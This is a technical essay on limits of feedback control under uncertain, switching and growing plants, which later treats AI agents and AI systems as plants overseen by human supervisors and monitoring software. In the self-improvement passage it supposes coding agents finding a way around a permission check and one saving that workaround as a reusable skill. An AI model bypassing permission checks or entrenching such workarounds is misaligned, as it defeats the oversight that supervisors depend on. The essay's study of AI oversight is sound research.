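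(m − 1)/(sum of 1/λ² over those m factors) < 1

With one growing state, the left-hand side is zero and there is no limit, which agrees with the one-state result. With two states that grow at the same rate, the limit is 1.41, and with ten it is 1.05. A push that reduces one state can enlarge another, and the controller can't schedule a later correction because the future directions are unknown. If the direction were constant and affected both states, and their growth factors differed, feedback could offset any amount of growth. The proof covers only symmetric matrices, for which the states grow independently along perpendicular axes.

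The unpredictable gain can also be in the sensor. *When Multiplicative Noise Stymies Control* (Ding, Peres and colleagues, 2016) studies a controller that sets the input exactly but observes the state multiplied by a random factor Z with mean 1 and variance σ². The best linear controller has the same limit on the growth factor as before, √(1 + 1/σ²). Here memory does help, because two readings of related states give more information than one. For a normal Z with σ = 1, a nonlinear controller that remembers the previous step can handle a growth factor of √2 + 0.0016, slightly above the linear limit of √2, so the linear limit is not the true one for this plant. The paper also proves that a true limit exists, because with a large enough growth factor, the probability that the state stays within any given bound goes to zero under every controller.

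### Switching between hidden modes

A gain redrawn at every step is an extreme case. Many plants stay in one configuration for a while and then switch to another. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, gives an exact condition for linear plants that switch at random among a finite number of modes, when the controller cannot observe the mode directly. (He also surveys limits for nonlinear plants that are unknown but fixed, which belong with the question of unknown structure.)

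The simplest example has one state and two modes:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + u(t) + noise

where A equals A₁ in one mode and A₂ in the other, and the plant switches with probability p at each step. Feedback can keep the mean square bounded if and only if

(A₂ − A₁)²·p·(1 − p) < 1

A short calculation explains the condition. When the state is large, the noise is small by comparison, so the controller can tell from the state's latest movement which mode the plant was just in, but not whether it has switched since. The controller's best input cancels the average value of A given that last mode, leaving an error with variance (A₂ − A₁)²·p·(1 − p)·x².

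With A₁ = 0, A₂ = 3 and p = 0.1, A averages 0.3 if the plant was last in the first mode, so the controller applies u = −0.3·x. The state's size is then multiplied by 0.3 nine times in ten and by 2.7 otherwise. Its mean square is multiplied by 0.81 at each step, so the loop is stable. At p = 0.5, A averages 1.5, so the controller applies u = −1.5·x, and the state's size grows by half at every step whichever mode occurs.

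With a gap of 3, p has to be below about 0.127 or above about 0.873. At p = 0.9 the plant switches almost every step, but the controller can predict the switch and prepare for it, so control is exactly as easy as at p = 0.1. Unpredictability limits control here, and the frequency of switching matters only because it affects how predictable the switches are. If the gap is below 2, the condition holds for every p.

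Growth can be fast in both modes. Values of 10 and 13 give the same condition as 0 and 3, because the controller can cancel the known part of the growth if its input is strong enough.

For a plant that switches rarely, the condition limits how short the average dwell time, 1/p steps, can be. A gap of 3 needs an average dwell time of at least about 8 steps, and a gap of 10 needs about 99. The required dwell time grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a plant that changes by larger amounts has to change much less often, even though the controller recognizes each mode after a single step.

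As with the random gain, the condition is about averages. At p = 0.2 and a gap of 3, the mean square grows by 44 per cent per step, but in four steps out of five a large state shrinks to 0.6 of its size. The controller would probably keep this plant bounded in the weaker, high-probability sense.

Guo's general theorem covers several states, inputs and modes. It replaces the simple inequality with a set of coupled matrix equations, which must have a positive definite solution for every mode. To check this condition, a designer needs the matrices of every mode and every switching probability. The theorem also requires that there be some feedback gain under which any two modes would move the plant differently, whatever non-zero state it starts from. This rules out plants whose modes look alike under every gain, but allows modes that look alike under one particular gain, like the two plants with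 a − b·k = 0.5 in the section on fitted models.

Guo also assumes that the plant can eventually get from any mode to any other, and this assumption matters more for a plant that gains capabilities. A plant that gains capabilities and never loses them violates this assumption, because it never returns to its earlier modes. If all its modes were on a known list, it would eventually reach the last one and stop changing, so the difficulty would be temporary. If it can enter modes that are not on the list, the theorem does not apply.

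### The price of continual change

A controller can keep a plant bounded and still perform poorly. Researchers often measure this with regret, the controller's total loss minus that of the best policy in a comparison class, chosen with hindsight. If regret over T steps grows more slowly than T, the average extra loss per step shrinks towards zero, so the controller eventually does about as well as the best policy. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average extra loss per step stays constant.

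*Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) proves that regret can be of the second kind when an unknown plant keeps varying. The plant is x(t+1) = A_t·x(t) + B_t·u(t) + w(t), where the matrices and the disturbance w can change at every step. The controller sees only the resulting states and costs. The numbers of state variables and inputs stay fixed.

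The result concerns two standard classes of policies. In a disturbance-action policy, the input is a fixed weighted sum of recent disturbances. In a disturbance-response policy, it is a fixed weighted sum of the recent states that would have occurred without control. For a constant plant, the two classes are equivalent and can approximate linear feedback as closely as desired. For each of these two classes and for linear feedback, Minasyan and colleagues construct an example with a varying plant in which that class achieves zero cost while the other two incur a fixed cost per step.

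To measure how much the plant varies, they collect into one object G_t the effects on the next state of an input applied now, one step ago, two steps ago and so on. In a one-state plant these are b_t, a_t·b_(t−1), a_t·a_(t−1)·b_(t−2) and so on. The system variability over an interval is the average squared distance of G_t from its mean over that interval:

Var(G) = average over t of |G_t − mean of G|²

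A plant's variability is in effect the variance of its response. For every σ up to 1/8, Minasyan and colleagues construct a random plant with an expected variability of at most σ² on which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least C·T·σ, where T is the number of time steps and C is a fixed positive constant.

In the construction, A_t is always zero, so the plant has no memory. One input acts through a gain that is redrawn at each step between 1 − σ and 1 + σ. This channel's output also contains a disturbance that randomly takes one of two nearly equal values. One step later, the same disturbance enters a second channel, where a controller that knew its value could cancel it exactly.

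The controller can only try to infer the disturbance from the first channel, where it cannot distinguish a slightly different disturbance from a slightly different gain. Setting that channel's input to zero would reveal the disturbance but roughly double the channel's cost. The comparison policy does not need to infer the disturbances because its formula takes them as given.

Since A_t is zero, this plant is open-loop stable because with no input, the state is just the latest disturbance, which is bounded. The linear regret is therefore a permanent extra cost, which can be small when σ is small, rather than a loss of control. The T·σ bound also depends on using a cost function that includes an absolute value. With a purely quadratic cost, the usual choice in control engineering, the same argument gives only T·σ², which is ten times smaller at σ = 0.1.

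The theorem's lower bound comes from random changes, as do the limits for random gains and hidden modes, so it does not imply that every highly variable plant is hard to control. For example, a gain that alternates between +1 and −1 has a large variance but is perfectly predictable, and a controller designed to expect the alternation could exploit that.

Another example by Minasyan and colleagues connects regret to stability. A one-state plant starts with a single disturbance of size 1, after which x(t+1) = ρ·x(t) + B_t·u(t), where B_t is +1 or −1 at random. A policy chosen with hindsight can use the first sign to remove the disturbance at once, for a total cost of 1. If the controller must act before the sign is known, the average state is multiplied by ρ at each step, whatever the controller does. The expected total cost is then at least about 5 for ρ = 0.9, and it grows in proportion to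 T for ρ = 1. A gain with random sign has zero control capacity, so only the plant's own decay limits the cost.

### Known plants and fixed plants

Linear regret arises in these theorems only when the plant is both unknown and varying. If the plant is unknown but fixed, the controller can learn it once, and the best result Minasyan and colleagues compare with for that case is regret of order T^(2/3).

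*Adaptive Regret for Control of Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gradu, Hazan and Minasyan, 2022) covers plants that vary but are known, meaning that the controller sees A_t and B_t after it acts at step t. It can then calculate the disturbance exactly, which the controller in the lower-bound example could not do. The paper's algorithm has low adaptive regret, which is the largest regret over any time interval, measured against the best policy for that interval. This measure suits a changing plant better because a single policy for the whole period may suit none of its phases. The bound is of order √T at worst, and smaller when the best policy's total cost grows more slowly than T. Gradu and colleagues mention a 2021 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, also for known plants, whose bounds depend on the length of each interval.

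Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds compare as follows:

| Plant | Regret over T steps | Extra cost per step at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Known, fixed | √T | 0.001 |
| Known, varying | √T | 0.001 |
| Unknown, fixed | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| Unknown, varying | T·√Var(G) + T^(2/3) | √Var(G) + 0.01 |

In the plant x(n+1) = a·(x(n) + B(n)·u(n)), the controller can usually work out B(n) after acting, so being told the gain then would not help. It does help when the goal is low regret, because the controller only has to match a fixed policy, which also cannot adjust its input to each new gain. Gradu and colleagues also assume that the plant is stable without control, or that the controller already has a way to stabilize it, so the question of how much growth feedback can offset does not arise.

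The last row of the table gives the bound for an algorithm by Minasyan and colleagues, which competes with disturbance-response policies. The algorithm divides time into short blocks. It probes the plant's response with random inputs of +1 and −1 in a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3) of the blocks, and acts on its current estimate in the rest. For a million steps, it probes in about 1 per cent of the blocks. The first term of the bound matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms, so no algorithm could do much better in general. That term is the larger of the two when the plant's response typically deviates from its mean by more than 0.01.

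The bound holds over any continuous interval, with variability measured within that interval. This matters for a plant that jumps and then stays constant. If the response changes by 0.2 halfway through a million steps, its standard deviation over the whole period is 0.1 and the bound is about 110,000. Within each half the plant is constant, so the bound is about 10,000 per half, or 20,000 in total. This total compares the controller with a separate best policy for each half.

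This advantage shrinks as jumps become more frequent, because the bound for each stretch includes the same T^(2/3) term, however short the stretch is. With 100 phases of 10,000 steps each, the bounds add up to about a million, or one unit of cost per step, which guarantees very little. Minasyan and colleagues prove a related limit for the estimation task inside their algorithm. When each measurement has a cost, no method can guarantee regret that scales suitably with length on every stretch at once. A controller for a plant with a short dwell time has to measure often enough to notice each new phase, and those measurements add cost even when nothing has changed.

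Linear regret is also avoidable against some classes of policies. Minasyan and colleagues show that a controller can achieve sublinear regret against linear feedback rules, u = K·x, if every candidate matrix K would keep the varying plant stable. Their method tries out a large grid of candidates. However, they prove that finding a nearly optimal K is NP-hard, even for a designer who knows all the matrices and costs in advance. The grid method's regret grows like T^(7/8) for one state and one input, so cutting the average regret per step tenfold takes 100 million times as many steps. With three states and two inputs, the exponent is 17/18, and the same improvement takes 10¹⁸ times as many.

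## Unknown structure and growing structure

Feedback can fail to control a plant with fixed but unknown equations if the plant's state changes faster than the controller can learn them. The limit depends on how much of the plant's structure the designer knows beforehand, and theorems give it exactly for some simple plants. A plant that gains new parts while the controller runs raises a further problem, because a controller that suited the old plant may have no setting that suits the new one.

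### One unknown number in a steep plant

Take the plant

y(t+1) = θ·f(y(t)) + u(t) + noise

where the controller knows the function f but not the number θ. If f grows no faster than a straight line, ordinary adaptive control copes with any θ. Guo surveys what happens when f grows like y to the power b, with b above 1 and Gaussian noise. For b below 4, certainty equivalence with least squares keeps the plant bounded. For b of 4 or more, every feedback law has a positive probability of letting the output grow without limit, faster than exponentially.

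The number 4 looks arbitrary, but a rough calculation shows where it comes from. If the noise has size 1, the response to an output of size |y(t−1)| reveals θ to within about 1/|y(t−1)|^b. The controller cancels its estimate of θ·f(y(t)), and the error that remains is the next output:

|y(t+1)| ≈ (|y(t)| / |y(t−1)|)^b

Let ℓ be the logarithm of the output's size. Then ℓ(t+1) = b·(ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)), and a solution of the form z^t requires z² − b·z + b = 0. The roots are real only if b is at least 4, and both are then above 1, so the logarithm itself grows exponentially. If b is below 4, the roots are complex, and the logarithm rises for a while and then falls.

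Suppose the output starts at 10 and the first estimate of θ is wrong by 1. For b = 3, the outputs are roughly 10, 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹, 10⁹ and then 1. The plant counts as stable even though its output reaches a billion. For b = 5, the outputs are 10, 10⁵, 10²⁰, 10⁷⁵ and so on. By the time the output reaches 10⁷⁵, the estimate of θ is right to about 100 decimal places, but the plant multiplies the remaining error by 10³⁷⁵, so the output keeps growing even though the estimates converge to the true value.

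Guo notes that without noise the problem is trivial for any b, since a single observation gives θ exactly. Li and Xie prove in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control* that 4 is also the limit when the noise is bounded, so the limit does not depend on rare large shocks.

The limit on the leading power falls as the number of unknown terms grows, and with enough of them any power above 1 can exceed it. Guo gives a test for plants with several unknown coefficients. For θ₁·y³ + θ₂·y², feedback fails if z³ − 3z² + z + 2 is negative for some z between 1 and 3. The polynomial equals −0.088 at z = 1.8, so no feedback law can keep the mean square bounded, although feedback could handle either term alone.

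Liu (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* that the limit falls from 4 to 3√3/2, or about 2.60, when the exponent is also unknown. At any one output, a larger coefficient looks the same as a larger exponent, so the controller needs data from outputs of two different sizes. The older, smaller output is less informative and limits the accuracy. Replacing ℓ(t−1) with ℓ(t−2) in the rough calculation gives Liu's limit.

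### A wholly unknown response

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, went further and assumed that the controller does not know f at all:

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + noise

The noise is bounded, and the designer knows only a limit L on how steep f is over long distances. For any slope above L, there is a constant c such that |f(x) − f(y)| is at most that slope times |x − y|, plus c. The constant allows f to jump and fluctuate over short distances. Feedback can keep every such plant bounded exactly when L is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.91.

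Guo describes a controller that works right up to this limit. It finds the past output closest to the present one and assumes that f has roughly the same value at both. It then aims for the midpoint of the range that the outputs have covered so far. Let R be the width of that range, and suppose the present output has just extended it by d. The guess at f can be wrong by L·d, so the next output can land that far from the midpoint and extend the range by another L·d − R/2. If this happens at every step,

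R(t+1) = (L + ½)·R(t) − L·R(t−1)

The range keeps growing if (L + ½)² is at least 4L, which again gives a threshold of 3/2 + √2 for L. At L = 3, the range can double at every step. At L = 2.5, a range that has just widened from 1 to 2 stops growing at 9.5. Xie and Guo also prove the harder result that no other controller could do better.

The impossibility half is a worst-case claim about a class of plants. Every feedback law fails for some f in the class, and different laws may fail for different functions. A designer who knew f could cancel it with u = −f(y), however steep it was. A linear plant with an unknown slope of 10 is also easy to control, because a slope measured in one place holds everywhere. So the theorem limits what a designer can guarantee from L alone, and a particular steep plant may be controllable. The Gaussian version of the b = 4 theorem is somewhat stronger in this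 respect, since each feedback law fails for a whole range of θ, though only with some probability.

Noise matters much less when f is unknown. Liu (2026) proves in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* that at the limit of feedback capability, some plant in the class escapes control even with no disturbance. Each new output is a point where the controller has never observed f, so the plant itself keeps creating uncertainty.

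The same paper extends the limit to plants with d states, each of which can affect all the others. The limit never rises as d grows, and it tends to 1. It is below 1.141 for 100 states and below 1.020 for 1,000. With more dimensions, the state has more directions in which to move away from all previously observed states. A plant with L below 1 stays bounded without control, so for 1,000 fully coupled states, a designer who knows only L can guarantee very little beyond what the plant would do on its own.

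Memory in the plant has a similar effect. Under Guo's condition, the limit is at most about 1.80 if f depends on the last two outputs instead of one, and at most 1.41 if it depends on the last three.

Networks are easier to control if their parts resemble each other. Li and Shi (2017), in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, study nodes that all follow the same unknown f and influence one another through links of known strength. With full information, the limit on L, the steepness of f that feedback can handle, is 2.91 divided by the largest total strength of the links into any one node. If that total is 2, the limit is 1.46 however many nodes there are, because each node's data help to control the rest. Adding nodes of the same kind therefore doesn't lower the limit, but adding links can, and doubling the largest total halves it.

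### Measuring too slowly

For a plant that moves continuously, the limit depends on how often the controller measures it. Guo considers dx/dt = f(x) + u, where f is unknown except that |f(x)| is at most L·|x| + c. The controller measures x every h units of time and holds its input constant in between. The limit comes from this sampling, because with continuous measurement the rule u = −(L + 1)·x would keep every such plant bounded, however large L is.

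If the product L·h is below log 4 (about 1.39), some controller can keep every plant in the class bounded. If it is above 7.53, then for every controller there is a plant in the class whose state grows at least as fast as powers of L·h/2. Guo's survey leaves the range between these two values open.

If a plant's growth rate can reach 10 per cent a day, measuring it every 13 days is enough to control it, but measuring every 76 days is not. Without control, a plant growing at the full rate would multiply by about 3.7 in 13 days and by about 2,000 in 76. These figures are for a plant with one state and a controller that can apply inputs of any size, so a real plant would probably need more frequent measurements.

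### A plant that gains a state

Now let the structure change while the controller runs. The plant dx/dt = x + u is unstable, and the rule u = −2x stabilizes it by turning the equation into dx/dt = −x. Suppose the plant then gains a second state z, which grows by itself, responds to x and acts back on x:

dx/dt = x + c·z + u

dz/dt = z + d·x

The controller still measures only x. Under u = −k·x, the loop is stable only if k is above 2 and below 1 − c·d. For c·d = 1, k would have to be both above 2 and negative, so no constant gain stabilizes the loop.

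With the old gain of 2, the state now grows like e^(1.41t). Raising the gain to 100 slows this only to e^(1.01t), which is about as fast as z would grow alone. The higher gain also makes the measurements misleading, because the controller measures only x, which is held to about 1 per cent of z in the growing motion.

A controller with an internal state of its own can stabilize the plant. For c = d = 1, one that works is

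dv/dt = 9v + x, with u = −14x − 125v

All three eigenvalues of the resulting loop are −1, so x, z and v decay to zero. But the controller is unstable by itself, as any one-state controller for this plant must be, so its output would grow without bound if the sensor failed.

The new state breaks two of the four classical assumptions behind adaptive control. The order rises from one to two, and the zeros are no longer stable, because z keeps growing while the controller holds x at zero. The relative degree and the sign of the gain stay the same. As with the slow actuator described earlier, an adaptive law that only raises k will raise it forever, although Mårtensson's search could in theory find a suitable controller.

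A new state does not necessarily have these effects. If z decays by itself, so that dz/dt = −z + d·x, any positive k above 1 + c·d stabilizes the plant. The old gain of 2 is already enough if c·d is below 1, and if it isn't, a rising gain eventually becomes large enough. Both versions add one state and two links to the plant. They differ in whether the new state is stable by itself and how strongly it is coupled to the rest.

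### Theories of plants that grow

Several branches of control theory deal with plants whose number of states changes. They differ mainly in what the designer must know about a new part.

Mironchenko (2025), in *Modeling and stability analysis of live systems with time-varying dimension*, calls plants that gain or lose components at discrete moments "live systems". An example is a power grid that connects new local networks. In his view, adaptive control can handle replacing a sensor or actuator with one that has similar dynamics but different parameters, but adding new sensors or actuators is outside its scope.

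A plant cannot settle to zero if new components keep arriving with non-zero states. Mironchenko therefore treats each arrival as an input and requires input-to-state stability, meaning that the effect of the starting state fades and the state then stays within a bound set by the size of the inputs.

Stable components do not guarantee that the plant's state stays bounded. Suppose that every component arrives with size 1 and decays like e^(−t), and measure the plant's state by the square root of the sum of the squared sizes. With one arrival per unit of time, the total just after each arrival settles at 1.08. With 100 arrivals per unit of time, it settles at 7.1. If the arrival rate keeps rising, so does the total, and Mironchenko points out that the state can go to infinity even though every component is stable. His theory puts no limit on the number of components, but the designer has to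 know how large new components' initial states can be and needs a single Lyapunov function that covers every configuration.

*On Dimension-Varying Control Systems* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares states that have different numbers of entries by repeating entries until the lengths match, so (1, 2) counts as the same point as (1, 1, 2, 2). It measures size by the root mean square, which gives 10,000 components of size 0.1 a size of 0.1, while Mironchenko's measure gives them a size of 10. Whether a growing plant counts as stable can therefore depend on whether the designer cares about the average component or the total, which is what would matter for the load on a power line.

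Liu and colleagues assume that the possible configurations are finite in number and all known, and that a switch never multiplies the state's size by more than a fixed factor. The second condition holds automatically when a member leaves a network. New members have to satisfy it, and Liu and colleagues warn that those that don't may destroy the network's structure. The plant is then stable if the configurations share a Lyapunov function, the jumps in the state stay bounded and each configuration lasts long enough.

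Plug-and-play control is closer to engineering practice because it tests a new part before admitting it to the network. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (Riverso, Boem and colleagues, 2014) gives every part of a large network its own controller, which treats the neighbouring parts as disturbances of limited size. To design a controller, the engineer needs a model of the part, limits on its states and inputs, and a bound on its coupling to its neighbours. The design procedure checks whether any controller could keep the part within its limits under the worst disturbance from its neighbours, and stops if none could. The state z in the first example would fail this test because it grows by itself and has no input of its own.

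In one simulation by Riverso and colleagues, a fault in a five-area power network cuts the inertia of area 4 from 8 to 1. The fault detector flags the fault two seconds later and disconnects the area, and only its two neighbours have to retune. The detector never raises a false alarm as long as the assumed error bounds hold. The trade-off is that it can miss faults smaller than the uncertainty in its model, and they show that the control action can help hide a fault. Their guarantee covers reconnecting repaired parts, whereas their earlier work on linear networks also allowed new parts to be added.

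### Choosing among candidate models

When the designer cannot describe a new capability but can list the possibilities, the controller can run one model for each, as in Narendra and Balakrishnan's design and the supervisory controllers Morse developed in the 1990s. A supervisor totals each model's squared prediction errors, usually discounting older ones, and connects the controller designed for the model with the lowest total. To avoid switching back and forth between models that predict about equally well, the supervisor waits a minimum time between switches or switches only when another model's total is lower by a clear margin.

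For the plant that gains z, two candidate models would be enough: the original equation and the pair of equations that includes z. After z appears, the first model's errors grow, and the supervisor switches to the controller with the internal state v.

Knowing a finite list of candidates for the growth exponent can help much more than knowing a narrow range. Liu proves that with such a list, the limit stays at 4 instead of falling to 2.60. Feedback can therefore handle a plant whose exponent is either 3 or 3.1, but not one whose exponent might be anything in between. A wrong exponent on the list differs from the right one by a fixed amount, which becomes detectable once the output is large. In a continuous range, some wrong exponents are too close to the right one for the data so far to exclude them.

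The method loses its guarantee if no candidate fits. Suppose every candidate has the form dx/dt = a·x + u, with a on a fine grid, and the plant has gained z with c·d = 1. Under the old gain of 2, the plant soon grows like e^(1.41t), and the candidate with a = 3.4 predicts this almost perfectly. The supervisor therefore raises the gain to 4.4, one more than a. The plant then grows like e^(1.22t), and the best candidate has a = 5.6, rising to 7.8 after the next switch. Prediction errors are tiny between switches, but each new model wrongly predicts the effect of changing the gain. The steady rise in a is the evidence that the candidates have the wrong structure.

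If the grid stops at a = 3, no candidate predicts well, which makes the problem easier to notice. But a supervisor that only ranks its candidates still connects the controller for the best of them, so it also needs to test whether that candidate predicts well enough.

### How long each configuration has to last

Even when the controller has a working rule for every configuration, switching among the rules can destabilize the plant, because another switch may disturb the state before the current rule has had time to settle it. The dwell-time condition gives a minimum time between switches that prevents this.

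Let V measure the size of the state, as a Lyapunov function does. Between switches, V shrinks at a rate of at least γ. At a switch it may rise, since different configurations may need different measures and a new part brings its own state, but it rises by at most a factor μ. After a time T with N switches,

V(T) ≤ μ^N · e^(−γT) · V(0)

Suppose that N is at most N₀ + T/τ, so that switches come on average no more than once every τ units of time, with an allowance of N₀ for occasional bursts. Hespanha and Morse introduced this average form of the condition in 1999. Substituting it gives

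V(T) ≤ μ^N₀ · e^(−(γ − ln μ/τ)·T) · V(0)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero if

τ > ln μ / γ

With μ = 4 and γ = 0.1 a day, τ must exceed 13.9 days. If the plant switches every 20 days on average, V is guaranteed to decay in the long run by about 3 per cent a day instead of 10. If it switches every 10 days, the bound grows and no longer guarantees stability, but the plant may still be stable because the condition is sufficient, not necessary.

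The calculation assumes that the right controller is in place from the moment of the switch. Suppose that it takes δ days to recognize the new configuration, and that V grows at a rate g in the meantime. The condition becomes

τ > ln μ / γ + δ·(1 + g/γ)

With a delay of five days, the average dwell time has to exceed 23.9 days when g = 0.1 and 43.9 days when g = 0.5. Each day of delay adds two days to the required average dwell time when g = 0.1 and six when g = 0.5, so faster detection can help more than a better controller.

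When no available controller gives a positive γ for a configuration, no dwell time is long enough. This was the case for the plant with z when the controller could only adjust k.

### AI agents that rearrange their own control loop

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) apply the dwell-time argument to an AI agent that runs a physical plant and may also alter its own control loop. They distinguish five levels of authority, each of which includes the powers of those below it. At level 1 the agent follows a fixed rule. At level 2 it adapts parameters and keeps a memory, and at level 3 it chooses among controllers and tools. At level 4 it changes how components such as estimators and planners connect, and at level 5 it revises its own goals and designs.

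They prove that the loop is stable if its basic decay rate γ exceeds the sum of several costs:

γ > (adaptation) + (design changes) + (delay) + ln ν₁/τ₁ + ln ν₂/τ₂

The adaptation term is the agent's speed of adaptation multiplied by the loop's sensitivity to it. The terms for design changes and delay have the same form. The last two terms apply the dwell-time condition again, to switches between controllers and to rearrangements of the architecture, where ν is the largest jump factor and τ is the average time between changes. Eslami and Yu call the whole inequality a stability budget because all these activities reduce the same margin.

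In their simulated plant, which has two states and two modes, adaptation and delay both increase the required dwell time. With a γ of 0.609 per second and a jump factor of 2.2, the average dwell time has to exceed 1.30 seconds without adaptation or delay. The boundary between stable and unstable runs in the simulations was close to that value. Adaptation at a rate of 0.15 reduces the margin by 0.12 and raises the required dwell time to 1.61 seconds. A delay of 0.03 seconds raises it further, to 1.90 seconds.

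The full budget had a weaker test, with only two runs. The run with costs of 0.39, below the margin of 0.609, converged, and the run with costs of 5.27 diverged. Both were so far from the boundary that they provide little evidence of how accurate the budget is in between.

A simple rule can enforce the dwell time. The agent switches one way only when a score rises above h, and back only when it falls below −h. If the score cannot change faster than M per unit of time, switches are at least 2h/M apart. This guarantee requires knowing M, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants in their conditions may be hard to verify for decision processes that involve large language models. If separate modules control the adaptation, the delays and the switching, no module can check the budget alone.

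The theorem requires the loop to be stable in every configuration the agent can reach, whenever the agent holds its parameters and design fixed. The designers also fix the library of tools and the set of permitted controllers before deployment. The theorem still covers an agent that gets better at choosing from that library, as long as the budget holds. If the agent obtains a tool outside the library, or the plant responds in a way it could not before, the designers have no decay rate or jump factor for the new configuration and cannot calculate the budget.

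## Whether models fitted to one AI system hold for the next version

In Eslami and Yu's framework, an AI agent controls the plant, or controlled process. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can also be the plant. The controller is then the people who supervise the system, together with their monitoring software. The fitted models they rely on may be curves that predict test scores from training compute, classifiers that read a network's internal activity, or just expectations based on how the last version behaved. Developers often replace a version within months, so it matters how well these models hold for the next one.

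### State, inputs and outputs of an AI system

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, writes the training of a language model as a control problem. The state w is the list of the network's weights, the input u is the update that the training algorithm applies, and the output y is a measure of behaviour, such as a toxicity score:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

The list c gives the strength of each weight's effect on the measured behaviour. Perrier presents this as a toy model, and it assumes that c is known and constant. In a real network, researchers would have to estimate c, and it would change as the weights changed, because behaviour is not a linear function of the weights.

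Machine-learning researchers call a model's weights "parameters", but during training the weights are states in the control sense, because the inputs change them. When training ends and the developer freezes the weights, they become parameters in both senses. The state is then whatever the system carries from one step to the next, such as the text in the model's context window and the files it is working on.

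Some deployed agents keep more than their weights. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, write an agent's lasting state as S = (B, A, θ), where B is the computing substrate, θ the weights, and A everything else the agent keeps, including memory, skills, tools and workflows. In each round of improvement, the system generates candidate changes from its experience, an evaluator selects one, and the system adopts it. An agent that writes itself a new skill changes A even if θ stays the same.

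| | Frozen model | Model in training | Deployed agent that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Context window, working files | Weights | Context window, files, memory, stored skills |
| Inputs | Instructions, permissions | Training updates | Instructions, permissions, edits to memory |
| Outputs | Answers, actions, logs | Test results at checkpoints | Answers, actions, logs, test results |
| Changes of structure | Someone connects a new tool | A new architecture | The agent acquires a tool or rewrites its workflow |

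Supervisors choose an agent's instructions and permissions, but not the web pages and emails it reads, which act as disturbances. A new tool gives the agent a new kind of action and usually a new source of disturbances. Adding an entry to an agent's existing memory changes the value of a state variable, while giving memory to an agent that had none adds a new state variable.

### Gains without a new base model

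A system can gain capabilities while its base model stays the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort these gains by source. Inference gain comes from using more computation on each task. Systems gain comes from what developers add after standard training, such as tools, fine-tuning for a narrow use, and scaffolds (software that runs a model in a loop and organizes its work). Asset gain comes from resources the original developer lacked, such as classified data or specialized hardware.

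Inference gain is the easiest to measure. On *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of end-to-end cybersecurity tasks, raising the spending limit from $5 to $10 increased the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 11.0 to 19.2 per cent with no change to its weights.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports results for three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks, along with earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. The models could use far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than published evaluations usually allow: 10 times as many on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, about 80 times on Humanity's Last Exam and about 600 times on the medical benchmark HealthBench. Scores on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and Humanity's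 Last Exam, kept rising well past the usual budget. Newer generations usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate each new version's abilities by more than it did the previous version's.

In one condition of these runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and could try again up to 999 times, which few real tasks allow. In the other condition, it could resubmit without this feedback.

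Goemans and colleagues give Google DeepMind's Big Sleep as an example of systems gain. It connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and they describe it as the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day, a software vulnerability that nobody had reported. Asset gain is harder to estimate because the assets are restricted. Goemans and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

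Whether this counts as a capability gain depends on what the plant includes. If the plant is only the model, doubling the budget doesn't change it, and the earlier test was too weak to reveal the ability. If the plant is the whole running system, raising the limit from $5 to $10 makes it a different plant from the one tested. The wider definition is more useful because a supervisor has to control the whole system.

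Learning after deployment mostly happens outside the weights. Goemans and colleagues describe current language models as largely static, because a network that learns new tasks tends to lose old ones, and they treat continual learning in the weights as a future source of gains. But agents can also learn by writing things down. Gong and colleagues list systems that store reflections on past attempts (Reflexion), reusable skills (Voyager) or whole workflows (Agent Workflow Memory), and a coding agent that revises its own orchestration code, which reportedly improved its benchmark scores. *CyberGym-E2E* tested a simple form of this. When agents that had failed a task started afresh with feedback from the failed attempt, their success rate on those tasks rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. Retrying without the feedback seldom helped.

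Stored experience can also preserve mistakes. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One retains nothing, while the other saves the workaround as a skill, gets a high task score and uses the workaround again. A later model trained on the second agent's workflows may learn to do the same.

### Predicting the scores of later models

Scaling laws are curves that predict a model's quality from the resources used to train it. They work well for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but less well for scores on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from existing studies and concluded that most tasks have no predictable scaling law. Some scores fall as models grow, some show no trend, and some stay flat and then jump. A change in the training data, validation data or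 experimental setup can also change the law. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably.

Better methods partly solve this problem. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without an intermediate measure, and finds that the fit is good. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. Its mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, and it also worked on model families it had not been trained on. But it needs the model's own earlier scores, so it is closer to tracking a plant than to predicting how a new one will behave.

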